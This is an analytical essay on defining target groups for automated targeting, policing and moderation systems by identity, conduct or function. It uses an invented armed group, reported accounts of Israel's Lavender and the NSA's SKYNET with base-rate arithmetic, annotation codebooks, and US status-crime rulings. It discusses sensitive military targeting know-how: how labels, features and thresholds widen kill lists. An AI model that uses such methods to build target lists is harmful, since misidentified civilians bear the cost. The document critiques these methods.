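# Defining a Target Group for an AI System: by What People Do or by Who They Are

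## Two ways to say who is in a target group

A target group is the set of people someone has authorised a system to act against. The action may be an air strike, an arrest, a frozen bank account or a deleted post. Armed forces, police, banks and social media companies all use such groups, and software now does part of the sorting. Some definitions are based on what people do, and others on who people are or what they belong to. This choice determines who ends up in the group by mistake and who ends up there because the rule's author intended it.

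A machine ordered to "act only against members of X" cannot identify them until someone states a criterion, the fact that makes a person a target. A human officer given the same order would rely on training and custom to decide who counts as a member. "Member" could mean someone who is on a payroll, has sworn an oath, regularly turns up with a rifle, or has a certain surname.

The word "terrorist" has the same gap. In *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis*, the philosopher of science Yee (2024) points out that governments, agencies within one government, and social scientists all disagree about its meaning. He cites a review of more than 100 definitions that had at most violence in common. Yee grants that researchers can tolerate this disagreement and even benefit from it, because rival definitions let rival values into the research. But someone who builds an automated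 system needs one precise definition. Militaries already use such systems. The Israeli military, for example, uses software called Lavender to identify alleged Hamas operatives. If nobody writes a definition down, the people who label the training data supply one through their choices, and it includes their biases.

### Three kinds of definition

An identity-based definition includes people in the target group because of what they are or what they belong to, regardless of what they have done. A conduct-based definition includes people because of specified acts, usually within a set period and with a particular state of mind. A function-based definition falls between the two. It includes only people who hold a certain role in the group, such as fighting for it. Like membership, a role continues when the person isn't performing it, but it can only be described by the acts it involves.

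Lawyers who study armed conflict have argued about all three, since soldiers have to know whom they may attack. Gaggioli (2018), in *Targeting Individuals Belonging to an Armed Group*, asks what "membership" of an armed group could mean and finds the same three candidates. If it means only that someone fights repeatedly, she argues, the word adds nothing to the existing rule that lets soldiers attack civilians while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. If it means being listed in the group's own records, the enemy usually cannot see them. She chooses function, as did the International Committee of the Red Cross in its *Interpretive Guidance* (2009). Its test is "continuous combat function", which means a lasting role of taking direct part in the fighting. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) leans towards identity. Under the manual, belonging to an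 armed group exposes a person to attack whether or not he takes a direct part in hostilities, because an attacker may attribute the organisation's hostile intent to him.

An invented armed group, the Front, makes the differences easier to see. Eight people live in it or near it:

- a commander, who is drawing up tonight's ambush
- a fighter, who took part in an ambush last week and is now asleep at home
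- a cook, who joined the Front, lives in its camp and has never carried a weapon
- a shopkeeper, who pays the Front every month because its men threatened to burn his shop
- a sympathiser, who has never met a member but posts praise for the attacks and writes that he stands with the Front
- a man who fought for the Front and left two years ago, and whose name nobody has struck from its roll
- the sleeping fighter's brother, who shares a phone with him
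- a recruit of 14, whom the Front took from his village, trained and armed, and who has not yet gone on an operation

### Identities by birth and by affiliation

"Every man of fighting age from the Front's home valley" and "everyone on the Front's roll" are both identity-based definitions, but they feel far apart morally. Nobody can choose or give up a birthplace, whereas a member can at least in principle leave, so a rule about affiliation gives people some control over whether it applies to them. Article 36, a British organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons, relies on this difference in its 2019 note *Targeting People*. According to the note, distinctions based on traits a person cannot easily change, such as sex, are especially hard to justify, unlike distinctions based on the insignia a person wears. Yee reports that the Obama administration used sex and age in this way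 before 2012, when it routinely left "military-age males" killed by drones out of its counts of collateral damage and so made them combatants by default.

The distinction between what people do and who they are is not always clear. The law of war forbids adverse distinction based on religion and political opinion as well as race and birth, although people do convert and change their minds. The ICRC observes that affiliation with an armed group may depend on individual choice, involuntary recruitment, or clan and family. When an armed group is a clan, "belongs to the group" and "was born into the family" can describe nearly the same people.

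### What the author of a conduct rule has to settle

Anyone who defines a target group by what people do has to list the acts that count, and the list can include much more than shooting. The ICRC's list includes wiretapping the enemy's high command and clearing mines the enemy has laid, but excludes a civilian's refusal to act as an informant, whatever the motive.

The rule must also limit the distance between act and harm, because almost anything people do in a war zone contributes to the war somehow, and without a cut-off the rule would include farmers and bankers. The ICRC requires that the act cause the harm in a single causal step. Planting a bomb therefore counts as taking a direct part, but assembling it in a workshop does not, even though an unbroken chain of events leads from the workshop to the explosion. Whether the act is indispensable does not matter. Supplying food is indirect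 even though an army cannot fight without it, while one lookout among several at an ambush takes a direct part even if the others could have managed without him.

A conduct rule must also specify the period it covers. On the ICRC's reading, participation starts with preparation for a specific attack, includes the journey there and back, and ends once the person has put the weapon away and turned to something else. A criminal statute may cover acts committed years earlier. The sleeping fighter is therefore no longer participating on the ICRC's reading, but is still covered by such a statute for the same ambush.

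State of mind is the hardest item for a machine to judge. The ICRC looks at the purpose shown by the act itself and mostly ignores what the person was thinking, because soldiers cannot read motives in a split second. It accepts the harsh result that civilians forced to fight, and children below the lawful recruitment age, can lose their protection. At an expert meeting reported by the ICRC (2008), one participant wanted to replace "likely" to cause harm with "intended" to cause harm. The organisers answered that wherever an observer can identify intent, harm is also likely. Others at the meeting called subjective intent a dangerous basis for loss of protection, since an attacker can rarely tell whether someone is voluntarily shielding a target or is a bystander. US law on international terrorism, as quoted by Yee, takes a middle course by requiring that the acts "appear to be intended" to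 intimidate civilians or sway a government.

The facts don't determine any of these choices. Some of the experts admitted this, saying that activities differ by very small degrees, that the law needs a clear line somewhere, and that cases just above and just below it will always look alike.

### What the author of a membership rule has to settle

A membership rule can't determine who belongs to a group until the group's boundaries are defined. Those boundaries are easy to define for an army with uniforms and a chain of command, but much harder for a network whose cells split and merge and whose leaders, as Gaggioli notes, may not know who belongs. The United Nations Security Council's phrase "any cell, affiliate, splinter group, or derivative" extends the group without setting a limit.

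Joining needs a definition as well. Gaggioli considers several possible criteria: training with the group, a pledge of allegiance, travel to its territory with the intent to enlist, a weapon from its stores, and a relationship that exists only online. She would require that the group gave the person a mission beforehand and that the person accepted it, freely or under coercion. A pledge alone does not meet this test because it involves only one side. A group's claim after an attack that an isolated attacker was a member usually does not meet it either.

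Someone must also decide who belongs to the group. Relying on self-declaration would include sympathisers. The group's own membership list is better evidence, but armed groups have reasons to exaggerate their numbers. A government can officially designate an organisation as dangerous and attach consequences to individuals, which may be enough for freezing assets. For the use of force, *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025) holds that the answer depends on objective facts about a person's function and conduct at the time, and that an executive designation cannot settle it.

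A function-based definition can be narrow or broad, depending on which roles it counts. The ICRC includes people who prepare, execute or command attacks, but not recruiters, financiers or propagandists. The US manual also includes people whose tasks resemble a regular army's combat support and service support. Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group in the DoD Law of War Manual* largely defends this approach because an enemy may also attack a regular army's logistics staff, but it cautions that the manual's wording could cover people who merely provide food.

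Finally, a definition by membership needs a rule for when membership ends, or anyone who left the group would count as a member for life. The ICRC accepts conduct as proof of leaving, such as lasting physical distance from the group and a return to civilian life. The US manual's standard is that the person has "unambiguously ceased" to belong.

### The eight people under the three definitions

The table applies a plain version of each definition to the Front. A different drafting choice would reverse the result in any cell that has an "if".

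| Person | Identity: has joined the Front and not left | Conduct: is now preparing, ordering, carrying out or returning from a specific attack | Function: has a standing role of fighting, or of planning or commanding attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commander | In | In | In |
| Fighter asleep at home | In | Out; in if the period covers last week | In |
| Cook | In | Out; in if the acts include feeding fighters | Out; in if support roles count |
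| Shopkeeper who pays under threat | Out | Out; in if the acts include payment, even forced payment | Out |
| Sympathiser who posts praise | Out; in if declaring allegiance is enough | Out; in if the acts include praise | Out |
| Man who left two years ago | Out; in if the roll decides | Out; in if the period has no limit | Out |
| Brother who shares the phone | Out; in if kinship counts | Out | Out |
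| Recruit of 14 | In; out if joining has to be voluntary | Out; in if the acts include training | In; out if the rule sets a minimum age |

The plain versions of the definitions all include the commander and exclude the shopkeeper, the sympathiser, the man who left and the brother. They differ on the sleeping fighter, the cook and the boy. The identity definition includes four of the eight people, the function definition three and the conduct definition one.

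That ordering doesn't always hold, though. If the author resolves every "if" in favor of including someone, the conduct-based and identity-based definitions each cover seven people, so a rule about conduct isn't necessarily narrow. But each leaves out a different person. The broadest conduct rule includes the shopkeeper, who acted out of fear, but not the brother, who has done nothing for the Front. The broadest identity rule does the reverse.

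### Criterion, indicator and threshold

So far we have assumed that someone knows the facts about the eight. A machine has only the data in its sensors and databases, which doesn't include membership in the group. Yee compares "terrorist" with height. Anyone with a tape measure can check a person's height, but an analyst has to infer from events whether someone is a terrorist, and then apply a value judgement. An indicator is the observable feature from which a system makes such an inference. It can be weak evidence that a person meets the criterion. Article 36 argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person who handles it a valid target, even together with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

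A rule that defines a target group by identity can still use behaviour as evidence, which makes such rules easy to misread. Just Security lists several of the US manual's possible signs of membership, including following the group's directions, entering safehouses closed to outsiders and travelling along particular clandestine routes. These are all things people do, but here they are evidence that someone belongs to the group. One way to tell which criterion a rule uses is to imagine that the system learns more about someone. Suppose a man used the Front's mountain path every week, and the system then learns that he was smuggling cigarettes on his own account. This clears him if the criterion is membership, but he stays on the list if the rule targets anyone who uses the path.

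Function is even harder to observe. The ICRC suggests that uniforms, distinctive signs, certain weapons or repeated participation in the fighting may reveal a combat role. Gaggioli objects that none of these examples is about function. A uniform indicates membership, even if its wearer is a cook, and repeated fighting is conduct. A system that relied on these indicators could have a written criterion based on function but in practice select people by membership or conduct.

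The third element is the threshold, the score above which a system treats a person as belonging to the target group. Moving it changes who is on the list without changing the definition. Views differ, for example, on how much a stay in an al-Qaeda guesthouse proves. According to Just Security, a US court in a detention case found such a stay "overwhelming" evidence that a man was part of al-Qaeda. Gaggioli would not accept a few days in such a house as sufficient for targeting, though she allows that it might support security detention. The standards differ partly because a detainee can still go free if the evidence turns out to be bad. The ICRC likewise ties the certainty an attacker needs to the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do.

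A threshold also needs a default for people about whom there is little data. Huston (2018) writes that when he advises commanders, he starts by treating every person as not subject to attack, and only then asks whether the person belongs to the armed forces or to an organised armed group. The opposite default would put anyone on the target list who could not show that they did not belong on it.

Even a careful default does not help the brother much. He is outside the target group in all three columns of the table, and only a rule about kinship would change that. But if the system tracks the phone, it attributes the fighter's calls and movements to him, and he can count as a member, a participant and a holder of a combat role all at once. Something similar has happened. A whistleblower on the US drone programme, whom Yee quotes, described countless cases of faulty intelligence. In some, analysts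 realised only months or years later that the phone they had been tracking belonged to the target's mother.

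## How a machine turns a definition into a list of people

A sound definition can still produce a wrong list if, for example, a fighter's phone passes to his brother. A system that learns from data can also produce a list that doesn't match the definition, because it works from examples rather than the written definition. Engineers show it people who belong to the group, and it searches for others who resemble them.

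Suppose a government wants a list of everyone in the Front. Its analysts start by labelling a few hundred people they already believe to be members. Engineers then collect possible indicators, called features, such as whom a person calls, where he sleeps and how often he changes his phone. A training procedure finds the combination of features that best separates the labelled members from everyone else. The engineers apply this combination to the whole population and give each person a score for how closely he resembles the labelled members. Finally, someone picks a threshold, and everyone above it goes on the list.

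Analysts apply the definition when they choose their examples, and nobody has to look at it again after that. If they label the cook as a member, the system learns what a cook's calls look like and gives higher scores to other people who order food in bulk. The target group can also change later, because a new feature or a lower threshold brings in new people. Whoever tests the finished list also needs a definition to decide which entries are correct, and may use a looser standard than the one in the original order.

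### What two coding manuals count

Armies rarely publish their labelling rules, but social scientists publish theirs in codebooks, which are instructions for human coders on which label to apply to which text. Two codebooks on political violence show how much it matters whether a label applies to the event or to the person.

*Global Contentious Politics Database (GLOCON) Annotation Manuals* (Duruşan, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues, 2022) gives rules for labelling news reports from India, China, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. The labelled reports are used to train and test software that finds protests and political violence in the news. Coders sort events into categories such as demonstrations, strikes and armed militancy, and separately sort participants into categories such as student, worker and militant, so someone at a peaceful march can be labelled a militant. Coders must rely on the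 article alone and disregard what they know about the country, so whether a man counts as a militant depends on how a newspaper described him.

The other codebook covers violence in Pakistan. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reprints it from earlier work and uses it to compare human coders with language models. The codebook's label for terrorism depends on the intended target. An attack on a shrine counts if the attackers mainly meant to hit non-combatants, but an attack aimed mainly at a police checkpoint doesn't, even if it harms civilians. Given a report of an ambush on a police patrol, a coder using this codebook would record an attack on government forces but not terrorism, while a GLOCON coder might record the attackers as militants.

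The Pakistan rule defines terrorism by conduct but also limits who can commit it. The act has to be the work of "subnational groups or clandestine agents", and coders use a different label when soldiers or police attack civilians. GLOCON similarly requires every event to have at least one participant from outside the state. Such clauses can change the results a great deal. Yee cites a finding that state forces in the Democratic Republic of Congo killed civilians in nearly twice as many incidents as non-state groups did. A model whose labels exclude states will miss most of that violence.

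One example in the Pakistan codebook is looser than the definition it is supposed to illustrate. In it, unidentified attackers injure a woman and her son, and the codebook classifies the attack as terrorism because it doesn't seem to single out these victims. The definition requires a political motive and a certain kind of perpetrator, but the report of the attack mentions neither. A model trained on many examples like this one would learn a wider category than the definition describes.

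Coders also disagree with one another. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On the 12 categories of the Pakistan codebook, their three human coders reached an average of only 0.46 with the original labels, while two of the language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.64 and 0.67. In another task, the same three people coded whether advisers in Cold War crises were discussing an adversary's domestic politics, and a more explicit codebook raised agreement among them from about 0.27 to 0.64. Expertise helped less than the clearer codebook. Specialists gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time on texts where the models agreed with one another, but only 60 per cent of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement between models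 to find the cases where the codebook is unclear. An army could do the same with its own labels before training a system on them.

### Lavender

The most detailed public account of a system that turns labels into a list of people to attack is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation of the Israeli software of that name by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. It relies on testimony from six anonymous intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and worked with AI to generate targets.

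By their account, the army widened the definition before the machine did anything. In earlier wars it had reserved the term "human target" for senior operatives, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, it decided to treat every operative of Hamas's military wing as a human target, regardless of rank. It had not routinely tracked junior operatives, so it needed another way to find them.

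The sources said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a rating from 1 to 100. The rating was an estimate of how likely the person was to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people, about one resident in 62.

The official criterion was membership of a military wing, but the labels covered more people. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He said this mattered even to someone who regarded those people as legitimate targets, because a system trained on their calls and contacts would treat civilian communication patterns as a sign of membership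 and pick out other civilians with the same patterns.

The army also changed the threshold. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", under constant pressure from above to produce more. He also said that the total depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". At times the army defined an operative more broadly, and the machine began to return police officers and civil defence workers, who in his view helped the Hamas government but hardly endangered soldiers. The two changes need different justifications, although B. describes them almost as one setting and they had the same effect on the people listed. Lowering the threshold means accepting weaker evidence that someone is a fighter, while broadening the definition adds people who aren't fighters.

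The 10 per cent error rate has a similar problem. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found it 90 per cent accurate in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and the army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without checking the underlying evidence. B. took the figure to mean that one target in ten didn't belong to the military wing. But Hamas also governed Gaza, so a policeman could be affiliated with Hamas without being in its military wing. If the checkers counted him as a correct result, the error rate by the army's own criterion was higher than 10 per cent. A single sample also can't give the error rate for lists the army produced with other thresholds and definitions.

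For junior targets, the sources said, the only human check before a bombing was to confirm that the person was male, because the military wings had no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name. This check would show if an operative had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had passed to another man. Other errors involved relatives of militants and people who shared an operative's name and nickname.

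Other software tracked the people on the list. One program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a marked person entered his family home, and the officer then marked the house for bombing. At first the army entered several thousand names into such programs: the members of Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank operatives, and anyone who had entered Israel on October 7. The army chose these people for their unit, their combat role or a specific act. Within weeks, one source said, the army had entered everyone Lavender had marked, including some minors. Another officer recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

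The Israeli army denies the core of this account. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom soldiers may attack. It says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. The army also denies having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. According to UPI (2024), a few days after the reports appeared, the army defended Lavender's role in collecting and analysing information about alleged Hamas targets.

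The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. McKernan and Davies (2024), in *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, gave the same figure of 37,000 in the Guardian, but +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so this isn't independent confirmation. The sources also differ on how long the mass bombing of junior operatives lasted. But +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described a machine that learns from lists of known militants, rates other people by their similarity to them, and ranks the results so that officers can set a threshold. He stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that any such system exists, though it doesn't prove how officers used one after October 7. Human Rights Watch (2024)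 later called Lavender's ratings "problematic and risky" in a review that drew partly on material the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims without access to the army's systems.

### SKYNET and the base rate

A list can also consist mostly of mistakes when the labels are good and the error rate sounds tiny. SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency, is the usual example. According to Yee, the agency collected metadata (such as who called whom and when, but not what they said) from more than 55 million phones in Pakistan. Engineers gave an algorithm the metadata of a small number of "known terrorists", and it searched the rest for similar patterns to find likely couriers, who carry messages between terrorists.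 The algorithm was therefore looking for a different category of people from the one in its examples, since a courier's role isn't the same as a bomber's or a commander's.

Yee reports a false positive rate of 0.18 per cent, which he attributes to leaked US slides. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the target group whom the system flags anyway. Applied to 55 million phones, it produces about 99,000 wrong flags. How many flags are right depends on two further numbers, the number of real couriers and the share of them that the system finds:

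share of flags that are right = (real couriers × share found) ÷ (real couriers × share found + everyone else × false positive rate)

Assume, purely for illustration, that there were 5,000 couriers, each with one phone, and that SKYNET found half of them. It would then flag 2,500 couriers and about 99,000 other people, so around 2.5 per cent of its flags would be right. Finding every courier would only raise this to about 4.8 per cent. The number of couriers makes a much bigger difference:

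| Real couriers (assumed) | Couriers flagged, if the system finds half | Other people flagged, at 0.18 per cent | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 250 | about 99,000 | 0.25 per cent |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | about 99,000 | 2.5 per cent |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | about 98,900 | 20 per cent |

The base rate is the share of real couriers in the whole population, about one in 11,000 if there are 5,000 couriers. The wrong flags far outnumber the right ones because this rate is so low, so Yee is mistaken in writing that the error rate is worrying because the base rate is high. To make even half of the flags right, the engineers would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.0045 per cent, a fortieth of the reported figure.

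SKYNET produced leads, so this does not mean that the United States attacked 99,000 people. A lead that is right one time in 40 can still help an analyst who has other evidence to check it against. But if the same output were used directly as a target list, almost everyone on it would have nothing to do with the group.

SKYNET's 0.18 per cent and Lavender's 10 per cent can't be compared directly because they measure different things. SKYNET's figure is the share of people outside the target group whom the system flagged, while Lavender's is the share of flagged people who didn't belong on the list. If 10 per cent of Lavender's 37,000 entries were wrong, the system flagged 3,700 of the more than 2.2 million people who weren't operatives, a false positive rate of about 0.16 per cent. On these figures, the two systems flagged outsiders at almost the same rate, but a much smaller share of Lavender's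 list was wrong because suspected operatives made up a far larger share of Gaza's population than couriers did of Pakistan's phone users, at least under the assumption of 5,000 couriers. If the same software were used where members of the target group were rarer, a larger share of its list would be wrong.

### Yee's three objections

Yee's main argument is about the label. He thinks most machine learning in counter-terrorism fails in three ways that better statistics would not fix.

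His first objection concerns "construct legitimacy", meaning whether the category is a sound one to measure. He doubts that terrorism is a single phenomenon, because applying the word requires a value judgement, for instance about which violence is legitimate or whether states can commit terrorism. Yee accepts that the term can work in narrower uses, such as identifying al-Qaeda operatives who have provably committed violence.

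"Criterion validity" is the extent to which a measure agrees with other measures that researchers already accept. Yee compares two models that used satellite data on attacks in overlapping regions. One team reported 95 per cent accuracy, while the other model had a false positive rate as high as 21 per cent. The comparison is weak because the first model predicted the type of weapon and the second predicted where attacks would happen, so the results don't contradict each other. Yee's evidence about missing data is stronger. In a widely used database of terrorist attacks, nearly half of those from 2002 to 2019 have no known perpetrator. A model can learn about attackers only from the rest, and identified attackers may differ from unidentified ones.

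The third objection, about "construct validity", is that a model may not measure what it is meant to. Yee is most concerned about drift over time. In the 1790s "terrorism" referred to violence by the French revolutionary government. A model trained on cases from that period would miss nearly every attack that people call terrorism today, even if it had learned its labels perfectly. Drift can also happen within months. According to the sources, this happened with Lavender when the meaning of "operative" widened and the system began to return policemen.

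What a feature indicates can change while the label stays the same. +972 Magazine describes a book by the commander of Unit 8200 that explains how to build a target machine much like Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include changing phones every few months and moving house often. In peacetime, such habits might distinguish a cautious operative from his neighbours. But one of the magazine's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, and the war displaced almost the entire population of Gaza. A model that still relied on these features would raise people's scores because they had fled their homes.

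Yee concludes that governments should use machine learning at most to find particular people they already regard as terrorists, for example by recognising a face, or a voice on an intercepted call. He thinks they shouldn't use it to find unknown members of a class or to predict attacks. He argues that nobody needed a general theory of terrorism to decide that Osama bin Laden was a terrorist. But he leaves some room for systems that a single agency uses under its own settled definition.

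This proposal takes the definition out of the software, but someone still has to decide which names go on the list. That person can apply a vague or shifting standard. Finding a named person is also difficult. Yee himself reports that Nexus 7, a US military tool for tracking known individuals and groups in Iraq and Afghanistan, was at best 70 per cent accurate. He also cites Operation Haymaker, a US drone campaign in Afghanistan, in which about 90 per cent of the more than 200 people killed were not the intended targets.

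### Would a label based on conduct do better?

Yee's objections all apply to the label "terrorist". A label such as "planted a bomb on this road in the past month" is much less open to the first, because two people who disagree about whether the bomber's cause was just can still agree that he planted the bomb. Choosing which acts to list still requires a value judgment, but other people can read the list and dispute it. The label is also less likely to change meaning from one year to the next. Investigators can check it against independent evidence such as footage or fingerprints, although attacks with no known perpetrator would still be missing from the training data.

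Even when a label is based on conduct, the resulting list may include people because of who they know or where they live. Suppose engineers train a system on people who have planted bombs and then run it on everyone's phone records. It will give high scores to people whose records resemble those of the bombers, whatever they have done. Some of them will have planted bombs, but others will be bombers' cousins, or mechanics who travel the same roads at night.

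The base rate also falls, because fewer people commit a specific act in a given month than belong to a group. If only 500 of the 5,000 imagined couriers carried a message in the relevant month, a conduct rule would move SKYNET from the second row of the table to the first, and only one flag in 400 would be correct. A narrower definition protects people only if the system also makes fewer errors.

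A system that detects the act itself, such as software that monitors a road and flags anyone who buries something there, avoids part of this problem. It will also flag farmers laying water pipes, and if bombs are rare, most of the people it flags may be farmers. But an analyst can look at the footage, or a patrol can dig up the object, to find out whether it is a bomb. An analyst who receives only a score of 83 for resembling a member of the Front has no similar evidence to check.

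## The ban on punishing people for a status

A score for resembling a member of the Front describes what someone seems to be, whatever they have done. US legislatures may not make being a certain kind of person a crime by itself. A status crime is an offence of being something, such as an addict, with no act required. Since 1962 the US Supreme Court has held that punishing people for a status violates the Eighth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments".

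Judges applying the ban had to work out how a status differs from an act and why the difference matters, and anyone who defines a target group for an AI system has to do the same. The ban is American constitutional law about punishment. It does not govern targeting or content moderation, because an air strike on an enemy fighter is not a sentence for a crime and a company that deletes a post is not a government. The Supreme Court has never extended the ban even to civil fines.

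### From needle marks to blankets

The ban began with the Supreme Court's *Robinson v. California* (1962). A Los Angeles police officer had stopped Lawrence Robinson in the street, although he was doing nothing illegal, and found scars, a scab and apparent needle marks on his arms. California law made it an offence to use narcotics or to "be addicted" to them, punishable by at least 90 days in jail. Robinson denied ever using narcotics and blamed the marks on an allergic condition. The judge told the jurors that they could convict him for the act of using or for the status of being an addict, and that an addict was open to arrest "at any time before he reforms". They found him guilty without saying which. The needle marks were only an indicator of past injections, which are acts, but the jury could treat addiction itself as the criterion.

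The Court overturned the conviction because it might have rested on addiction alone. The justices reasoned that addiction is an illness, which people can contract innocently, from prescribed medicine or even before birth. They wrote that even one day in prison would be cruel and unusual punishment for the "crime" of having a cold. But they left states free to punish anyone who used, bought, sold or possessed narcotics. States could also force people into treatment because they were addicted, and even confine them for it, as long as the aim was not to punish them.

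*Robinson* didn't settle whether a state could punish addicts for what they do because of their addiction. According to *Can we punish for the acts of addiction?*, an article that favours a broad reading of the case, most state courts barred punishment only for the addiction itself, not for acts such as possessing the drug. An opinion in the Supreme Court's *Budd v. California* (1966) urged the justices to decide whether a state may punish alcoholics for showing symptoms of their illness.

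In *Powell v. Texas* (1968), the Supreme Court considered whether the ban on punishing a status also protects acts that result from that status. Texas had convicted Leroy Powell, an alcoholic, of being drunk in public. Four justices, led by Thurgood Marshall, voted to uphold the conviction because Powell had committed an act that society has an interest in preventing, even if the act was in some sense involuntary. Four others, led by Abe Fortas, voted to overturn it because they thought no state may punish a person for a condition he is powerless to change, and the trial court had found that Powell's drinking and his appearance in public were both part of his disease.

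Byron White cast the deciding vote in *Powell v. Texas*. He had dissented in *Robinson*, but he reasoned that if that decision stood, states could not punish addicts for using drugs either. By the same logic, Texas shouldn't punish a chronic alcoholic with an irresistible urge to drink for being drunk. But the offence was being drunk in public, and Powell hadn't shown that he was unable to stay off the streets that night, so White voted to uphold the conviction. He seemed sympathetic to homeless alcoholics, who could avoid neither drinking nor being on the street. The law professor McJunkin, in *Grants Pass and the Pathology of the Criminal Law* (2025), counts five justices who suggested that a state may not punish truly unavoidable conduct. Powell still lost by five votes to four, and the Court did not agree on how to read *Robinson*.

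The Supreme Court took up homelessness in *City of Grants Pass, Oregon v. Johnson* (2024). Grants Pass has about 38,000 residents, some 600 of them homeless, and its only shelter was a religious charity with 138 beds. The city banned camping on public property and defined a campsite as any place where someone puts bedding "for the purpose of maintaining a temporary place to live", so a blanket in a parked car could be enough. Offenders paid fines, the city could bar repeat offenders from the parks for 30 days, and anyone who defied that order risked up to 30 days in jail. A federal appeals court had ruled that cities couldn't punish people for sleeping outside when there were more homeless people than available beds.

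The Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three. Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the ordinances prohibited acts, whether the camper was homeless, a backpacker or a student protester. He relied on Marshall's opinion in *Powell* and confined *Robinson* to laws that punish "mere status". He also objected to a test of involuntariness on practical grounds, since police would have to decide whether someone who had turned down a bed was homeless involuntarily, and whether a bed is available to a smoker if the shelter bans smoking. He added that defendants have other legal protections, such as the defence of necessity and the limits on selective prosecution.

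Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the city had made it a crime to be homeless. Under the ordinances, a stargazer could lie on a blanket in the park because she had a home to go back to. The deputy chief of police operations said he knew of no one with a home who had received a ticket for illegal camping. The council president had wanted to make homeless people uncomfortable enough to "move on down the road". Gorsuch replied that selective enforcement would raise a different constitutional claim, which nobody had brought. He may be right about the law, but the police testimony is the best evidence of whom the ordinances affected, and it doesn't support his picture of them applying to backpackers and students too.

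### Three reasons for the ban

The oldest reason for the ban is that guilt requires an act. Without that requirement, the state could punish people for what they might do. Justice Harlan objected in *Robinson* that California was punishing "the bare desire to commit a criminal act". The requirement protects the addict, although Justice White thought that the proof of Robinson's addiction included proof that he had chosen to take drugs. It doesn't protect the homeless sleeper, because spreading out a blanket is an act. It also gives the Front's cook little protection, because a legislature could prohibit joining the group or making its meals. Only a law against being on the group's membership roll would punish him without an act, which is why offences of belonging to an organisation are a difficult case.

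Another reason for the ban is that people may not have chosen their status. This is most convincing for a baby born addicted and least convincing for an adult who knew the risk. The Supreme Court in *Robinson* didn't ask which kind of addict it was dealing with, so the blamelessness of some addicts protects them all. The homeless sleeper may have lost her home to a rent increase, a wildfire or a violent partner. Gorsuch stressed that many people refuse shelter. In Portland, they declined more than 70 per cent of about 3,500 offers. But refusing a bed isn't the same as choosing to be homeless. One woman in Grants Pass needed a nebuliser at least every four hours and couldn't have used it in her room at the shelter. The cook has as good a claim as the addict if his clan handed him over, but this reason doesn't protect him if he volunteered.

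The last reason is that people can't end a status at will. Someone who has committed a crime can decide not to do it again, but California treated an addict as continuously guilty, and he couldn't stop being addicted that evening by deciding to. The homeless sleeper can't decide to have a home by nightfall, though she can leave town or do without the blanket. McJunkin points out that most homeless people leave homelessness fairly quickly, so the status is often temporary even though nobody can end it at will. The cook can end the status by leaving the camp, unless the Front shoots deserters.

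A person can enter a status freely and then be unable to leave it, or be forced into it and later have a chance to leave. A definition that covers only "voluntary members" is therefore ambiguous until its author says whether joining or staying must be voluntary.

If the cook joined freely and can leave, none of the three reasons protects him much. The ban on status crimes is therefore a weak argument against membership rules in general. It is a much stronger argument against rules based on birth, kinship or illness, because a person may have done nothing to acquire the status, may not have chosen it and may be unable to leave it.

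### Status, involuntary conduct and blameless conduct

McJunkin thinks Sotomayor's dissent combines three complaints: that the city punished a status, that it punished involuntary conduct, and that it punished blameless conduct. He argues that accepting any one of them would unsettle criminal law well beyond homelessness.

American law already uses status to decide who is guilty, at least when combined with an act. People with felony convictions may not possess guns, and a parent can be guilty of failing to do something that a stranger has no duty to do. Courts also interpret "voluntary" broadly. They have found voluntary conduct even where someone had dragged the defendant into a prison or taken him by force into a place that was off limits to him. Several states have abolished the insanity defence for people who understood what they were doing but couldn't stop themselves. McJunkin adds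 that a right to do whatever one can't avoid would cover urinating in the street as well as sleeping there, because courts applying a test of involuntariness couldn't weigh the harm to others.

A group of criminal law scholars told the Court that any punishment is too much for someone who sleeps outside because she has nowhere else to go, since her conduct is blameless. McJunkin finds this argument more promising. But many regulatory offences already punish acts that are harmless in themselves, and some punish accidents that nobody could have avoided.

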